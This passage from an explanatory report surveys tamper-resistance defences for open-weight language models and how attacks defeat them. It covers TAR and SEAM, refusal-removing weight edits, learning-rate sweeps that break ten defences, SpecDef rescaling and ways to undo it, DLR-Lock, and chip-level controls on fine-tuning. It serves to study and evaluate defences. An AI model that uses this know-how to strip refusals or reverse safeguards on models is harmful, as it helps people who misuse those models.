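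This scoring method treats a collapse during the attack as a failure, whereas Henderson and colleagues would count it as the defence working. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that preserving the model's abilities during an attack is the attacker's problem. Their argument is reasonable for damage the attack causes, but it doesn't apply to damage that was there before the attack, which honest users would notice.

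The best defended model in *TamperTest* scored 0.321, barely above the 0.316 of an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions from each test, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Tampering without training

TAR and SEAM simulate fine-tuning during training because their designers expected attackers to fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that a pretrained model often already has the harmful knowledge an attacker wants. The attacker then only needs to stop the model from refusing, which may not require any training.

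They tested two well-known methods. One edits the weights to remove an internal signal associated with refusals, and the other starts a cooperative answer for the model to continue. Both need access to the model but no harmful training run, so an attacker would probably try them before paying for fine-tuning.

Editing the weights was much more effective. The table shows results for versions of Llama 3.1 8B on one set of harmful requests, with general knowledge measured before the attack.

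| Version | Harmful answers before the edit | Harmful answers after the edit | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

These figures favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variations of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variation worked. However, ten variations chosen in advance achieved about 85 percent of the full effect on average.

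SEAM did not self-destruct when the researchers applied a single edit to the whole model, and its general knowledge score fell only from 63.0 to 61.5 percent. The self-destruction depends on an attack following gradients from harmful examples, which this edit does not do. TAR resisted the edit better, but it had already lost 20 points of general knowledge. On a second set of requests, the edit raised the share of harmful answers from 0 to 96 percent for SEAM and from 4 to more than 60 percent for TAR.

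*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports similar weaknesses in three models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard. Malicious instructions, partly written answers and changes to internal values all substantially increased harmful responses. The paper recommends that developers test models against changes to prompts, internal values and weights before release. These attacks bypass the safeguard instead of breaking it, as De Sutter described attackers doing with obfuscated programs.

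Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It follows TAR's general plan, but its inner loop simulates the weight edit instead of fine-tuning. The developer applies the edit to a copy of the model, measures how readily the copy produces harmful answers, and adjusts the original to make those answers less likely.

On a version of Google's Gemma with 1 billion weights, ART reduced the edit's success rate from 93 to 49 percent. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the rate from 80 to 64 percent, and adding it to TAR reduced the rate from 76 to 55 percent. With ART alone, the model refused 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none.

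ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning. In another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with a different setup from the table's, fine-tuning succeeded 76.6 percent of the time against ordinary safety training and 76.8 percent against ART. Against ART combined with TAR, fine-tuning succeeded 43 percent of the time and the weight edit 67 percent. The combination was the most balanced defence in the experiment, but both attacks still often succeeded, and each new kind of attack had required training against it specifically.

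Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards will stay vulnerable as long as they protect a model's refusals without removing its harmful knowledge. Some developers therefore try to keep the model from learning that knowledge by filtering the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

### The case for partial resistance

Few of these researchers claim that their defences would stop a determined attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues write that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance and that developers should use it to supplement other measures. Henderson and colleagues present self-destructing models as a defence to use alongside licences and limits on access. Tamirisa and colleagues also give a legal reason to use tamper resistance, which is that developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and may breach it by releasing a model whose safeguards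 anyone can remove.

Despite their criticisms, Qi and colleagues accept that resistance to weaker threats would be useful. A defence meant only to stop harmless fine-tuning from accidentally weakening refusals does not have to withstand a search through dozens of attack settings.

Some of the evidence supports this more modest aim. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL made almost no difference to malicious attacks, but it reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. The tuned defences did best when only 2 percent of the training data was harmful, which is roughly what an honest user might have in a badly checked dataset. SEAM's results with mixed data also suggest that it offers some protection against such mistakes, although these results come from its own designers.

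RepNoise can fail this easier test too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by RepNoise on 100 harmless examples and restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. They used examples already known to weaken refusals, so a typical honest user would probably do less damage. Still, developers cannot assume that a defence built for malicious training will also handle harmless training.

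Partial resistance may also discourage people who would make one quick attempt and give up. It deters them less if they can download a version whose safeguards someone more skilled has already removed. Its value also depends on how much it worsens the model for everyone else. SEAM's designers measured a loss of less than one point on their general tests, while Kuo and colleagues measured a loss of five points on a different model. A developer might accept either loss to prevent accidents. The losses measured for TAR, from about 10 points to more than 25, would be much harder to justify for that purpose alone.

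Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe such protection the way laboratories rate safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer therefore knows what kind of attack the safe resisted and for how long, but has no guarantee that nobody can open it. A comparable rating for a model would specify which changes the testers tried, how much training they used, how many times they repeated each attack and what the worst result was.

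## Rescaling weights so that further training fails

TAR and SEAM change what a model computes, so they can make it worse at ordinary tasks. A developer could instead look for different weights that give the same outputs but make the model very hard to train. People who only run the model should notice little or no difference. Among defences for readable weights, this method is the closest to software obfuscation, which also rewrites a program without changing what it does. Unlike obfuscation, which is meant to hinder understanding, this method mainly hinders training.

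### A network that breaks when touched

*MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) presents a method to stop people from disguising stolen networks. A network usually still works after small changes to its weights, so a thief can alter them slightly and pass the network off as their own. The method rewrites the network so that such changes stop it from working properly.

The method adds neurons, units that each combine their inputs into one number. Some of the new neurons share the computation of an existing one, with weights of very different sizes. Others come in pairs whose large outputs cancel. Suppose one neuron in a pair contributes 1,000 to a later sum and the other −1,000. If a thief changes either contribution by 1 percent, the sum is wrong by 10, which may be more than the genuine signal.

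The researchers tested the method on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.4 percent accuracy. Random changes of 5 percent to the original weights lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. After the rewrite, accuracy began to fall when the changes reached about one part in ten million, and changes of less than 1 percent reduced it to 10 percent, the same as guessing. Further training also ruined the network unless it barely changed the weights.

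The network was tiny, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer before the rewrite. Szentannai and colleagues argued that finding the added neurons would take an impractical amount of computing, but they did not test this with an actual attack. Such fragility would also be a problem in a language model, because developers usually store its weights with only a few significant digits, and rounding alone could break the model.

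### Why steep curvature forces small steps

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, gave the idea a mathematical basis by asking how many training steps an attacker needs. They considered three ways to raise that number and chose to increase the curvature of the loss. Another way was to look for weights from which training gets stuck at a poor result, but such weights are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The last was to move the weights far from any useful harmful version of the model, but a capable model is usually close to one already.

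Curvature is how quickly the gradient, or slope, changes as the weights move. Near the best value $w^*$ of a single weight $w$, a loss with curvature $L$ is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}L(w-w^*)^2$. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the distance from the best value as follows:

$$w_{\text{new}} - w^* = (1-\eta L)(w - w^*)$$

Suppose the curvature $L$ is 10 and the weight starts 1 unit too high. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, one step lands on the best value. With $\eta = 0.15$, the weight overshoots and ends up 0.5 too low. With $\eta = 0.3$, its offset from the best value goes from 1 to −2, then 4, then −8, and training diverges. The step size therefore must stay below $2/L$. If the curvature rises to 1,000, this limit falls from 0.2 to 0.002.

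Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all of a model's weights. The steepest direction limits that step size, so progress in the gentler directions becomes extremely slow. With only one weight, the smaller step size would not slow training, because the steeper slope would compensate for it.

Classical results give the number of steps that is enough to guarantee success. If $d$ is the initial distance from a solution and $\epsilon$ the remaining error that the trainer accepts, the numbers for ordinary gradient descent and for a faster method due to Yurii Nesterov are

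$$k = \frac{(Ld)^2}{\epsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

The two formulas measure error differently, but both give a number of steps that grows with $L$. A hundredfold increase in curvature multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by about 10. These numbers of steps are sufficient, but fewer may also be enough. A larger number therefore weakens the attacker's guarantee without proving that a particular attack will be slow, so experiments are still needed to test that.

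### Two numbers with a fixed product

A developer can raise the curvature without changing the output. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. If $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the network multiplies its input by 6. Changing the weights to $a = 0.02$ and $b = 300$ still multiplies the input by 6, so the output is the same for every input.

Adding 0.01 to $a$ changes the first network's output from 6 to 6.03, and the second's from 6 to 9. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-t)^2$, where $t$ is the desired output, its largest curvature at the solution is $a^2+b^2$, which is 13 for the first network and about 90,000 for the second.

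Suppose the model has another weight, $c$, which affects the loss separately with a curvature of 1. Halving the error in $c$ takes about nine training steps with a step size of $1/13$, but about 62,000 with a step size of $1/90{,}000$.

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, rescaled two matrices that are multiplied together, making one 100 times larger and the other 100 times smaller. Plain gradient descent then diverged at two of the three learning rates tested and stalled at the third. Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step for each weight separately, still worked at all three, though more slowly. Attackers normally fine-tune language models with Adam or something similar, so a defence needs to do more than rescale weights in this way.

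### How SpecDef rescales a model

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. The stretching factors are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of a single weight matrix $B$ can put a floor under the steepest curvature of the whole model:

$$s_{\max}(H) \ge g\,s_{\max}(B), \qquad g = s_A\,s_C\,u\,v$$

Here $H$ is the table of all the model's curvatures, and $s_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. The factor $g$ combines $s_A$ and $s_C$, which are singular values from the calculations before and after $B$, with two numbers between 0 and 1, $u$ and $v$. These measure how well the directions that the matrices stretch line up. If either $u$ or $v$ is zero, the floor is zero and there is no guarantee. Otherwise, enlarging $s_{\max}(B)$ raises the floor.

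Their method, Spectral Deformation or SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor $\alpha$. It then inserts a layer next to each one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and leaves another unchanged, with $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the calculation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3000 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

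SpecDef needs no training, and rescaling ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-weight gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds. The developer chooses $\alpha$ so that any training step small enough to be stable is too small to teach the model anything. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one millionth, which suggests an $\alpha$ of around a million, although smaller values were often enough in tests.

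### What happened in the tests

The main test used a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which other researchers had removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Rosati and colleagues tried to train it back to 60 percent accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions. Without SpecDef, this took 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$ applied to 25 singular values in each of five layers, the model collapsed within about ten steps in every run at all five learning rates, and accuracy stayed at or below 20 percent. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled.

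Removing refusals was harder to prevent. In tests that trained an ordinary Llama model on harmful answers, SpecDef gave mixed results with $\alpha$ at 10,000 or less, and some runs produced harmful answers sooner than without it. With $\alpha$ at a million, every run collapsed by the first check, after ten steps, and a classifier rated no more than about 4 percent of answers as harmful on average. On gpt-oss-20b, an $\alpha$ of 1,000 failed to stop the LoRA attack, but 10,000 made every run collapse.

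Weak rescaling can help the attacker, because steeper curvature produces larger gradients. At the lowest learning rate, a model protected by RepNoise gave harmful answers about 10 percent of the time after almost 2,600 steps. After a SpecDef rescaling of 1,000, it reached 70 percent harmful answers in about 40 steps without collapsing.

The researchers also tried training methods designed to cope with steep curvature. The most effective, Muon, could still retrain the model at $\alpha = 1{,}000$, but every run collapsed at $\alpha = 100{,}000$. An attacker can also take smaller steps by lowering the learning rate. In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion, $\alpha = 10{,}000$ prevented the model from relearning Van Gogh's style at one learning rate but not at a rate a hundred times lower. Only values of a million or more gave clear protection at every rate they tried.

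SpecDef preserved the model's ordinary abilities much better than TAR did. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than about one point. But SpecDef still has drawbacks for honest users. Rescaling every layer can double the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues also found that quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, immediately made a rescaled model unstable. They tested quantization as an attack, but many hobbyists quantize models to fit them on a home computer.

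The researchers stopped each run once perplexity doubled, so the tests show that ordinary fine-tuning quickly damages the model, but not whether an attacker could repair it by continuing to train.

### Earlier defences at other learning rates

The same researchers retested ten earlier defences with the biosecurity questions, and all ten defences failed once the researchers varied the learning rate. The table shows the average number of training steps that versions of Llama with 8 billion weights needed to pass 60 percent accuracy.

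| Version | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| SpecDef, $\alpha = 10{,}000$ | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

At the lowest learning rate, accuracy was still about 31 percent after 510 steps, so someone who tested TAR only at that rate would conclude that it worked. At a rate five times higher, it failed after 126 steps. TAR slowed the attack at every rate, but running a few dozen extra steps takes very little compute.

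Rosati and colleagues found that most of these defences had not made the weights' singular values unusually large. They suspect that the defences instead leave the loss nearly flat in the directions that matter for harmful training, so that small steps achieve little. To support this, they applied SpecDef to the protected models with a multiplier of only 10. RepNoise, which had lasted 510 steps at a low learning rate, then failed after 26. Rescaling can therefore remove a safeguard as well as protect one, depending on the size of the multiplier.

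Rescaling can also distort comparisons between models. Deep Ignorance, one of the ten defences, filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled Deep Ignorance's filtered and unfiltered models without changing their outputs, then trained both on the biosecurity questions. The table shows the results after 293 steps, averaged over three runs.

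| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The unfiltered model, which had seen the dangerous material, could thus look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that removing information from a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They also suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once scaling is accounted for. That suggestion goes further than their results support. Even after rescaling, the filtered model scored six points lower on new questions than the original unfiltered one, although with three runs the gap could be due to chance.

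### The cost of undoing it

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on their own approach. It applies to defences that slow training by raising its curvature as high as the developer likes, while leaving the model's outputs essentially unchanged. If the training data has a maximum size and the fixed operations between weight matrices cannot greatly amplify small changes, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature that far. Most modern networks roughly satisfy both conditions.

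Their theorem states that an attacker who knows about the rescaling can reduce the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ by making the model at most about $k$ times as large, without changing what it computes. If ordinary training works again once the largest value is down to $r$, the attacker needs

$$k = \frac{\log M}{\log r}$$

Suppose $r$ is 10. If the developer raises the largest singular value to a million, the attacker's model has to be six times as large, and if the developer raises it to a trillion, twelve times as large. The extra factor of a million takes the developer almost no effort, but it only doubles the model size the attacker needs.

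When SpecDef had rescaled only one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attack needed at most three extra layers, even with $\alpha$ set to a billion. The model then scored above 60 percent on the biosecurity questions within 30 training steps.

Undoing SpecDef took more computing resources when it had rescaled nearly every layer of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. Rosati and colleagues report that the attacker's model had to be about 4, 6 and 10 times as large for settings of 100,000, a million and ten million respectively. One enlarged model, with 4.99 billion weights, used 9.3 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 1.63, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Many gaming cards have that much memory, but a tenfold increase would be a more serious obstacle for a model that already needs several data-centre processors.

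These figures are upper limits on what an attacker needs, because the theorem shows only that an attack of this size is sufficient. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef does not hide its extra layers and that an attacker could undo the defense more directly. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that an informed attacker can detect and reverse all known rescalings of this kind with negligible effort.

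Using training to find weights that are hard to train might hide the change better, but Sakamoto and colleagues call this "self-defeating" because it relies on the same kind of optimisation that the defence is supposed to defeat. They tested it with 29 settings and three learning rates on a small digit-recognition network. No run made the network nearly as fragile as a simple rescaling does while keeping its outputs the same.

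### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish between a safety regime and a security regime. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. Someone might accidentally weaken a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for another purpose, or a training process might unintentionally reward unsafe behaviour. In the security regime, motivated attackers with varying skills and budgets look for a way around the defence. Their theorem rules out strong guarantees only in the security regime. Even there, they expect the added difficulty to deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but not a government developing weapons.

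SpecDef fits the safety regime less well than this suggests, because it prevents accidental damage to refusals by blocking fine-tuning of every kind. The hobbyist who wanted to improve the model's Welsh would end up with a broken model. People could run and inspect a rescaled model but not adapt it. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions can resist training on particular kinds of data, which would make the method more useful to honest users.

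### Defences the theorem does not cover

The proof covers only defences that raise curvature through the weights. It does not rule out other defences, such as flattening the loss around harmful training, although the existing examples failed when the learning rate changed. Rosati and colleagues suggest exploring hardware attestation, compiling models into a form that is harder to modify, and functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of a chosen calculation, instead.

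Sakamoto and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, propose making each training step require more memory or computation. A computer can discard most intermediate values when it runs a model, but it has to store or recalculate them when it trains one. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces one part of each layer with a chain of roughly 140 thin layers that computes nearly the same thing. The number of weights stays about the same, but training produces many more intermediate values.

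They fine-tuned locked and unlocked versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on Wikipedia text. The locked version never matched the unlocked one's best result. The locked version needed at least 6.4 times as much computation to reach its own best result as the unlocked version needed to reach that same result in a model with 0.6 billion weights, and 13.3 times as much in one with 1.7 billion. Using LoRA did not remove the disadvantage.

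Unlike SpecDef, DLR-Lock only approximates the original model, and the 8-billion-weight version's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 73.0 to 58.1 percent. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the limited training they gave the replacement parts. With specially written software, the locked model took 1.22 times as long as the original to process long inputs and 2.35 times as long to process short ones.

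DLR-Lock also increases the computing resources needed for harmless fine-tuning, because its effect does not depend on what the training data contains. An attacker can remove the lock by training ordinary parts to imitate the locked ones, which takes roughly as much computation as applying the lock. That is a lot of computation for a single use, but one attacker could do it and publish the unlocked model for everyone else.

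## Limits on fine-tuning built into AI chips

Defences built into weights have to work on whatever computer the attacker chooses. Some researchers want to restrict the computer instead. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a government can count and inspect chips, but it cannot count copies of a file. However, researchers designed most of these restrictions to enforce export controls or oversee the training of the largest new models, and harmful fine-tuning takes much less computing power.

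### Chips that need a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had a valid operating licence and up-to-date firmware (its lowest-level software). The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences and renew them periodically.

A licence can also run out after a certain amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers. Once these are used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner gets another licence. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a licence for $10^{21}$ operations lasts about 12 days. The chip can check the licence without an internet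 connection, so researchers call this offline licensing.

The licence has to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop, but cannot forge the regulator's signature on a renewal.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that a firmware update could add offline licensing to some existing chips within a year. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that an attacker might defeat firmware checks by disturbing the chip's power supply, as attackers did with the Xbox One. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through future chips, each checking for authorisation separately. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

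### Chips that report or limit training

Chips could also produce evidence of how they were used, which a developer might use to prove how much computing went into a model, or which data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each chip attaches a signed receipt to its results and other chips add up the receipts. If three chips contribute $2 \times 10^{22}$, $3 \times 10^{22}$ and $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the final receipt could show only that the total was below $10^{23}$, which keeps the details private.

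The keys that sign the receipts stay inside the chips. If an owner refuses to provide receipts, the chips keep working, so a government has to respond in another way, such as by blocking further sales to that owner.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing a computing budget for each chip. A central authority would decide whether to extend the budget, and a chip that reached its limit would shut down or become very slow. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an analysis by the research institute RAND which found that the H100 already counts its operations and could compare the count with a licensed maximum. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an attacker.

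### Flexible guarantees in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, puts each AI chip in a tamper-responding enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes between them. Besides erasing its keys, the enclosure could respond to tampering by blowing microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

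The guarantee processor runs updatable software, so it could measure many things, including computing used, training data, location and a model's test results. The chip's owner alone could have the power to change the rules, or a group of states could have to approve each update jointly. The processor might require an update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. A milder design would instead fall back on a permanent set of basic rules, which would still allow approved models and small clusters of chips.

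### What exists in 2026

Some of the technology needed for such limits is already on sale. AI chips can verify their firmware and attest to what they are running, although attackers have forged such reports. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

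The parts that would meter or restrict training are much less advanced. Ansari reports that on-chip metering has no working prototype. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the necessary hardware secure enough. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested one way to slow a chip, but only in simulation. Cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced the speed of some language-model calculations by up to 80 percent. They tested calculations used to run models and assumed that no attacker could alter the chip.

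No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires chips to restrict training. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train. A 2023 US order required reports on large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both measures relied on figures from the companies, with no independent technical check.

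The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which is about the location of chips. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the government up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips for checking whether someone has diverted them. The options include inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers a signal within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender.

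The chip industry's trade group called these requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip export bills to the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware and postponed any slowing of chips until after a feasibility study. A chip that complied with the act could still fine-tune any model its owner had downloaded.

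### Far below the thresholds

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites two findings that harmful fine-tuning requires few examples. One team compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes.

These figures are in dollars and minutes, while the legal thresholds count operations. A common rule of thumb gives a rough conversion. If a model has $N$ weights and the training text contains $D$ words or word fragments, training takes about

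$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama 2 70B on a million word fragments, far more than a few dozen short examples contain. That takes about $4.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or seven minutes at an H100's top speed. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ is about 24 million times higher. Even the $10^{23}$ operations that the European Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model is about 240,000 times higher.

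The revoked US order also covered computing clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Lermen and colleagues needed only one graphics processor to remove Llama 2's refusals.

A regulator could set a much lower limit, but the chip would then run out of permitted operations during ordinary use. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each word fragment, a third as many as training. Writing three million fragments with Llama 2 70B would therefore take as many operations as training it on one million. A hospital could easily generate that much text.

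Petrie, Aarne and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the AI development that uses the most computing power. They call restrictions on small-scale computing "largely futile", because people with bad intentions can almost always find some unrestricted chips.

### Telling harmful training from harmless training

A chip that limited only training would have to distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. Those results come from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise their work.

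Even if a chip could recognise training, that would not reveal the training's purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the part of the FlexHEG proposal on international governance, explains that whether a computation is malicious usually depends on what someone does with the result, rather than on the computation itself. The same search for flaws in a computer system can help its owner fix them or help a criminal break in. A chip, like an enclave, would therefore have difficulty distinguishing harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning.

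A guarantee processor might do better by checking the training data. It might detect and block certain kinds of risky biological data, which could make it harder to add a dangerous ability. But examples that remove refusals can be ordinary prose, which the processor might miss. A stricter rule would allow only datasets that an auditor had approved, but the hobbyist would then need approval for each new collection of Welsh texts.

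The processor could also test each model after training, as an enclave could, but these tests might likewise miss harmful changes. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues say that designing tests to withstand deliberate attempts to fool them is a very difficult open problem.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes to prevent misuse mainly by keeping model weights away from attackers. Developers would encrypt powerful models so that they could run only on approved devices with their safeguards in place. The paper accepts that malicious people could still fine-tune models on consumer chips, but argues that they would pose little threat because they probably could not obtain the weights of powerful models. That argument does not cover open-weight models, because their weights are public.

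### Old chips and gaming cards

Petrie and Aarne estimate that protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become uncompetitive. Older chips stop being useful for training the largest new models because newer chips do the work much faster. But the older chips remain fast enough for fine-tuning, so an attacker could keep using them for as long as they worked.

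The FlexHEG proposal would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes recalling the cards people already own as impractical, and concludes that restricting new ones would probably not hamper malicious users enough to justify the cost. CNAS also aims its mechanisms mainly at data-centre chips.

Very large models are harder to fine-tune on such hardware. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download would fill the memory of about 20 H100s before any training began. Chip controls could make it harder to assemble that many chips, at least for people who could not rent them or buy older ones. But an exemption for small clusters might well cover 20 chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that tampering with a few chips would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning, whereas breaking rules on large-scale development would require tampering with many.

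### Control the chips or the weights?

Gomes argues that governments should focus on hardware instead of restricting the release of weights. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of them have regions with graphics processors, so much of the world relies on models that others have trained. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial copies and less transparent suppliers. Restrictions on weights would also do nothing about harmful fine-tuning of closed models. And governments have more success controlling physical goods than software, as the US found when it tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s.

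Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a certain size. The most capable models would run only as approved copies on verified hardware. Chips would also regularly report that they comply, and would lose some of their abilities if they did not.

These rules do not solve the fine-tuning problem that Gomes uses to criticise other policies. Gomes faults European law for missing small but dangerous changes to models, yet the first rule also has a size threshold. The second would stop people from freely copying the most capable models, so those models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. The third confirms that a chip follows the rules, but none of the proposed rules restricts what anyone trains.

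Gomes replies to concerns about older chips by comparing hardware governance to the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals, which worked although old equipment stayed in use for years. The comparison fits harmful fine-tuning less well than it fits the training of new frontier models. Each unprotected chip contributes only a small part of the work of training a frontier model, but one person with one old machine can fine-tune an existing model and share the altered version for everyone else to download. Hardware controls have a stronger case as a way to influence which models developers train and release.

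### Surveillance, power, security and cost

A system that can disable chips gives considerable power to whoever controls the licences. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use it to monitor legitimate research, hurt commercial rivals or cut off political opponents, and that even allied countries might avoid chips that another country could disable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule, or using the chips only to verify claims, which would give governments no new power to disable chips. Gomes also proposes public records of every enforcement decision, independent audits and rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

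The controls could also create new security problems. Someone who stole the licensing keys or found a flaw in the update system could potentially disable many chips at once, including those in hospitals. The FlexHEG design keeps its self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Routine maintenance could also set off a false tamper alarm in the enclosure and destroy an expensive chip.

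Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to meet a regulation, and 20 percent with high-level political support. For a $1 billion data centre, that is $10–20 million, $50 million and $200 million.

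## How much delay a defence buys and what one break costs

Anti-tamper engineers usually promise delay rather than prevention, so the value of a defence depends on how long it holds and what people can do in the meantime. The Xbox One's protection lasted until newer consoles had largely replaced it, which was as long as Microsoft needed. For an open-weight model, the useful period is harder to define. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. A defence that held for six months might give software companies time to fix many of the flaws that a new model could help criminals find.

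The delay also ends for everyone at the same time, because the first team to unlock a model can publish its copy. If ten teams would need between two and twenty months, the defence protects the public for two months. Experiments on software protection often measure the average time an attacker needs, which matters much less than the shortest time.

### One person's work, everyone's copy

A class break, which defeats the protection for everyone, costs each user less as more people benefit from it. Let $R$ be the one-time cost of finding the attack, $c$ the cost of applying it for each further user, and $n$ the number of users. The average cost per user is

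$$A(n) = \frac{R}{n} + c$$

Suppose a console attack and a model attack each cost $200,000 to research (all figures here are invented). Each console owner then has to spend $150 on parts and labour to modify a device, while a model user only has to download the unlocked copy for $2.

| Users | Average cost, console | Average cost, model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,150 | $200,002 |
| 100 | $2,150 | $2,002 |
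| 10,000 | $170 | $22 |
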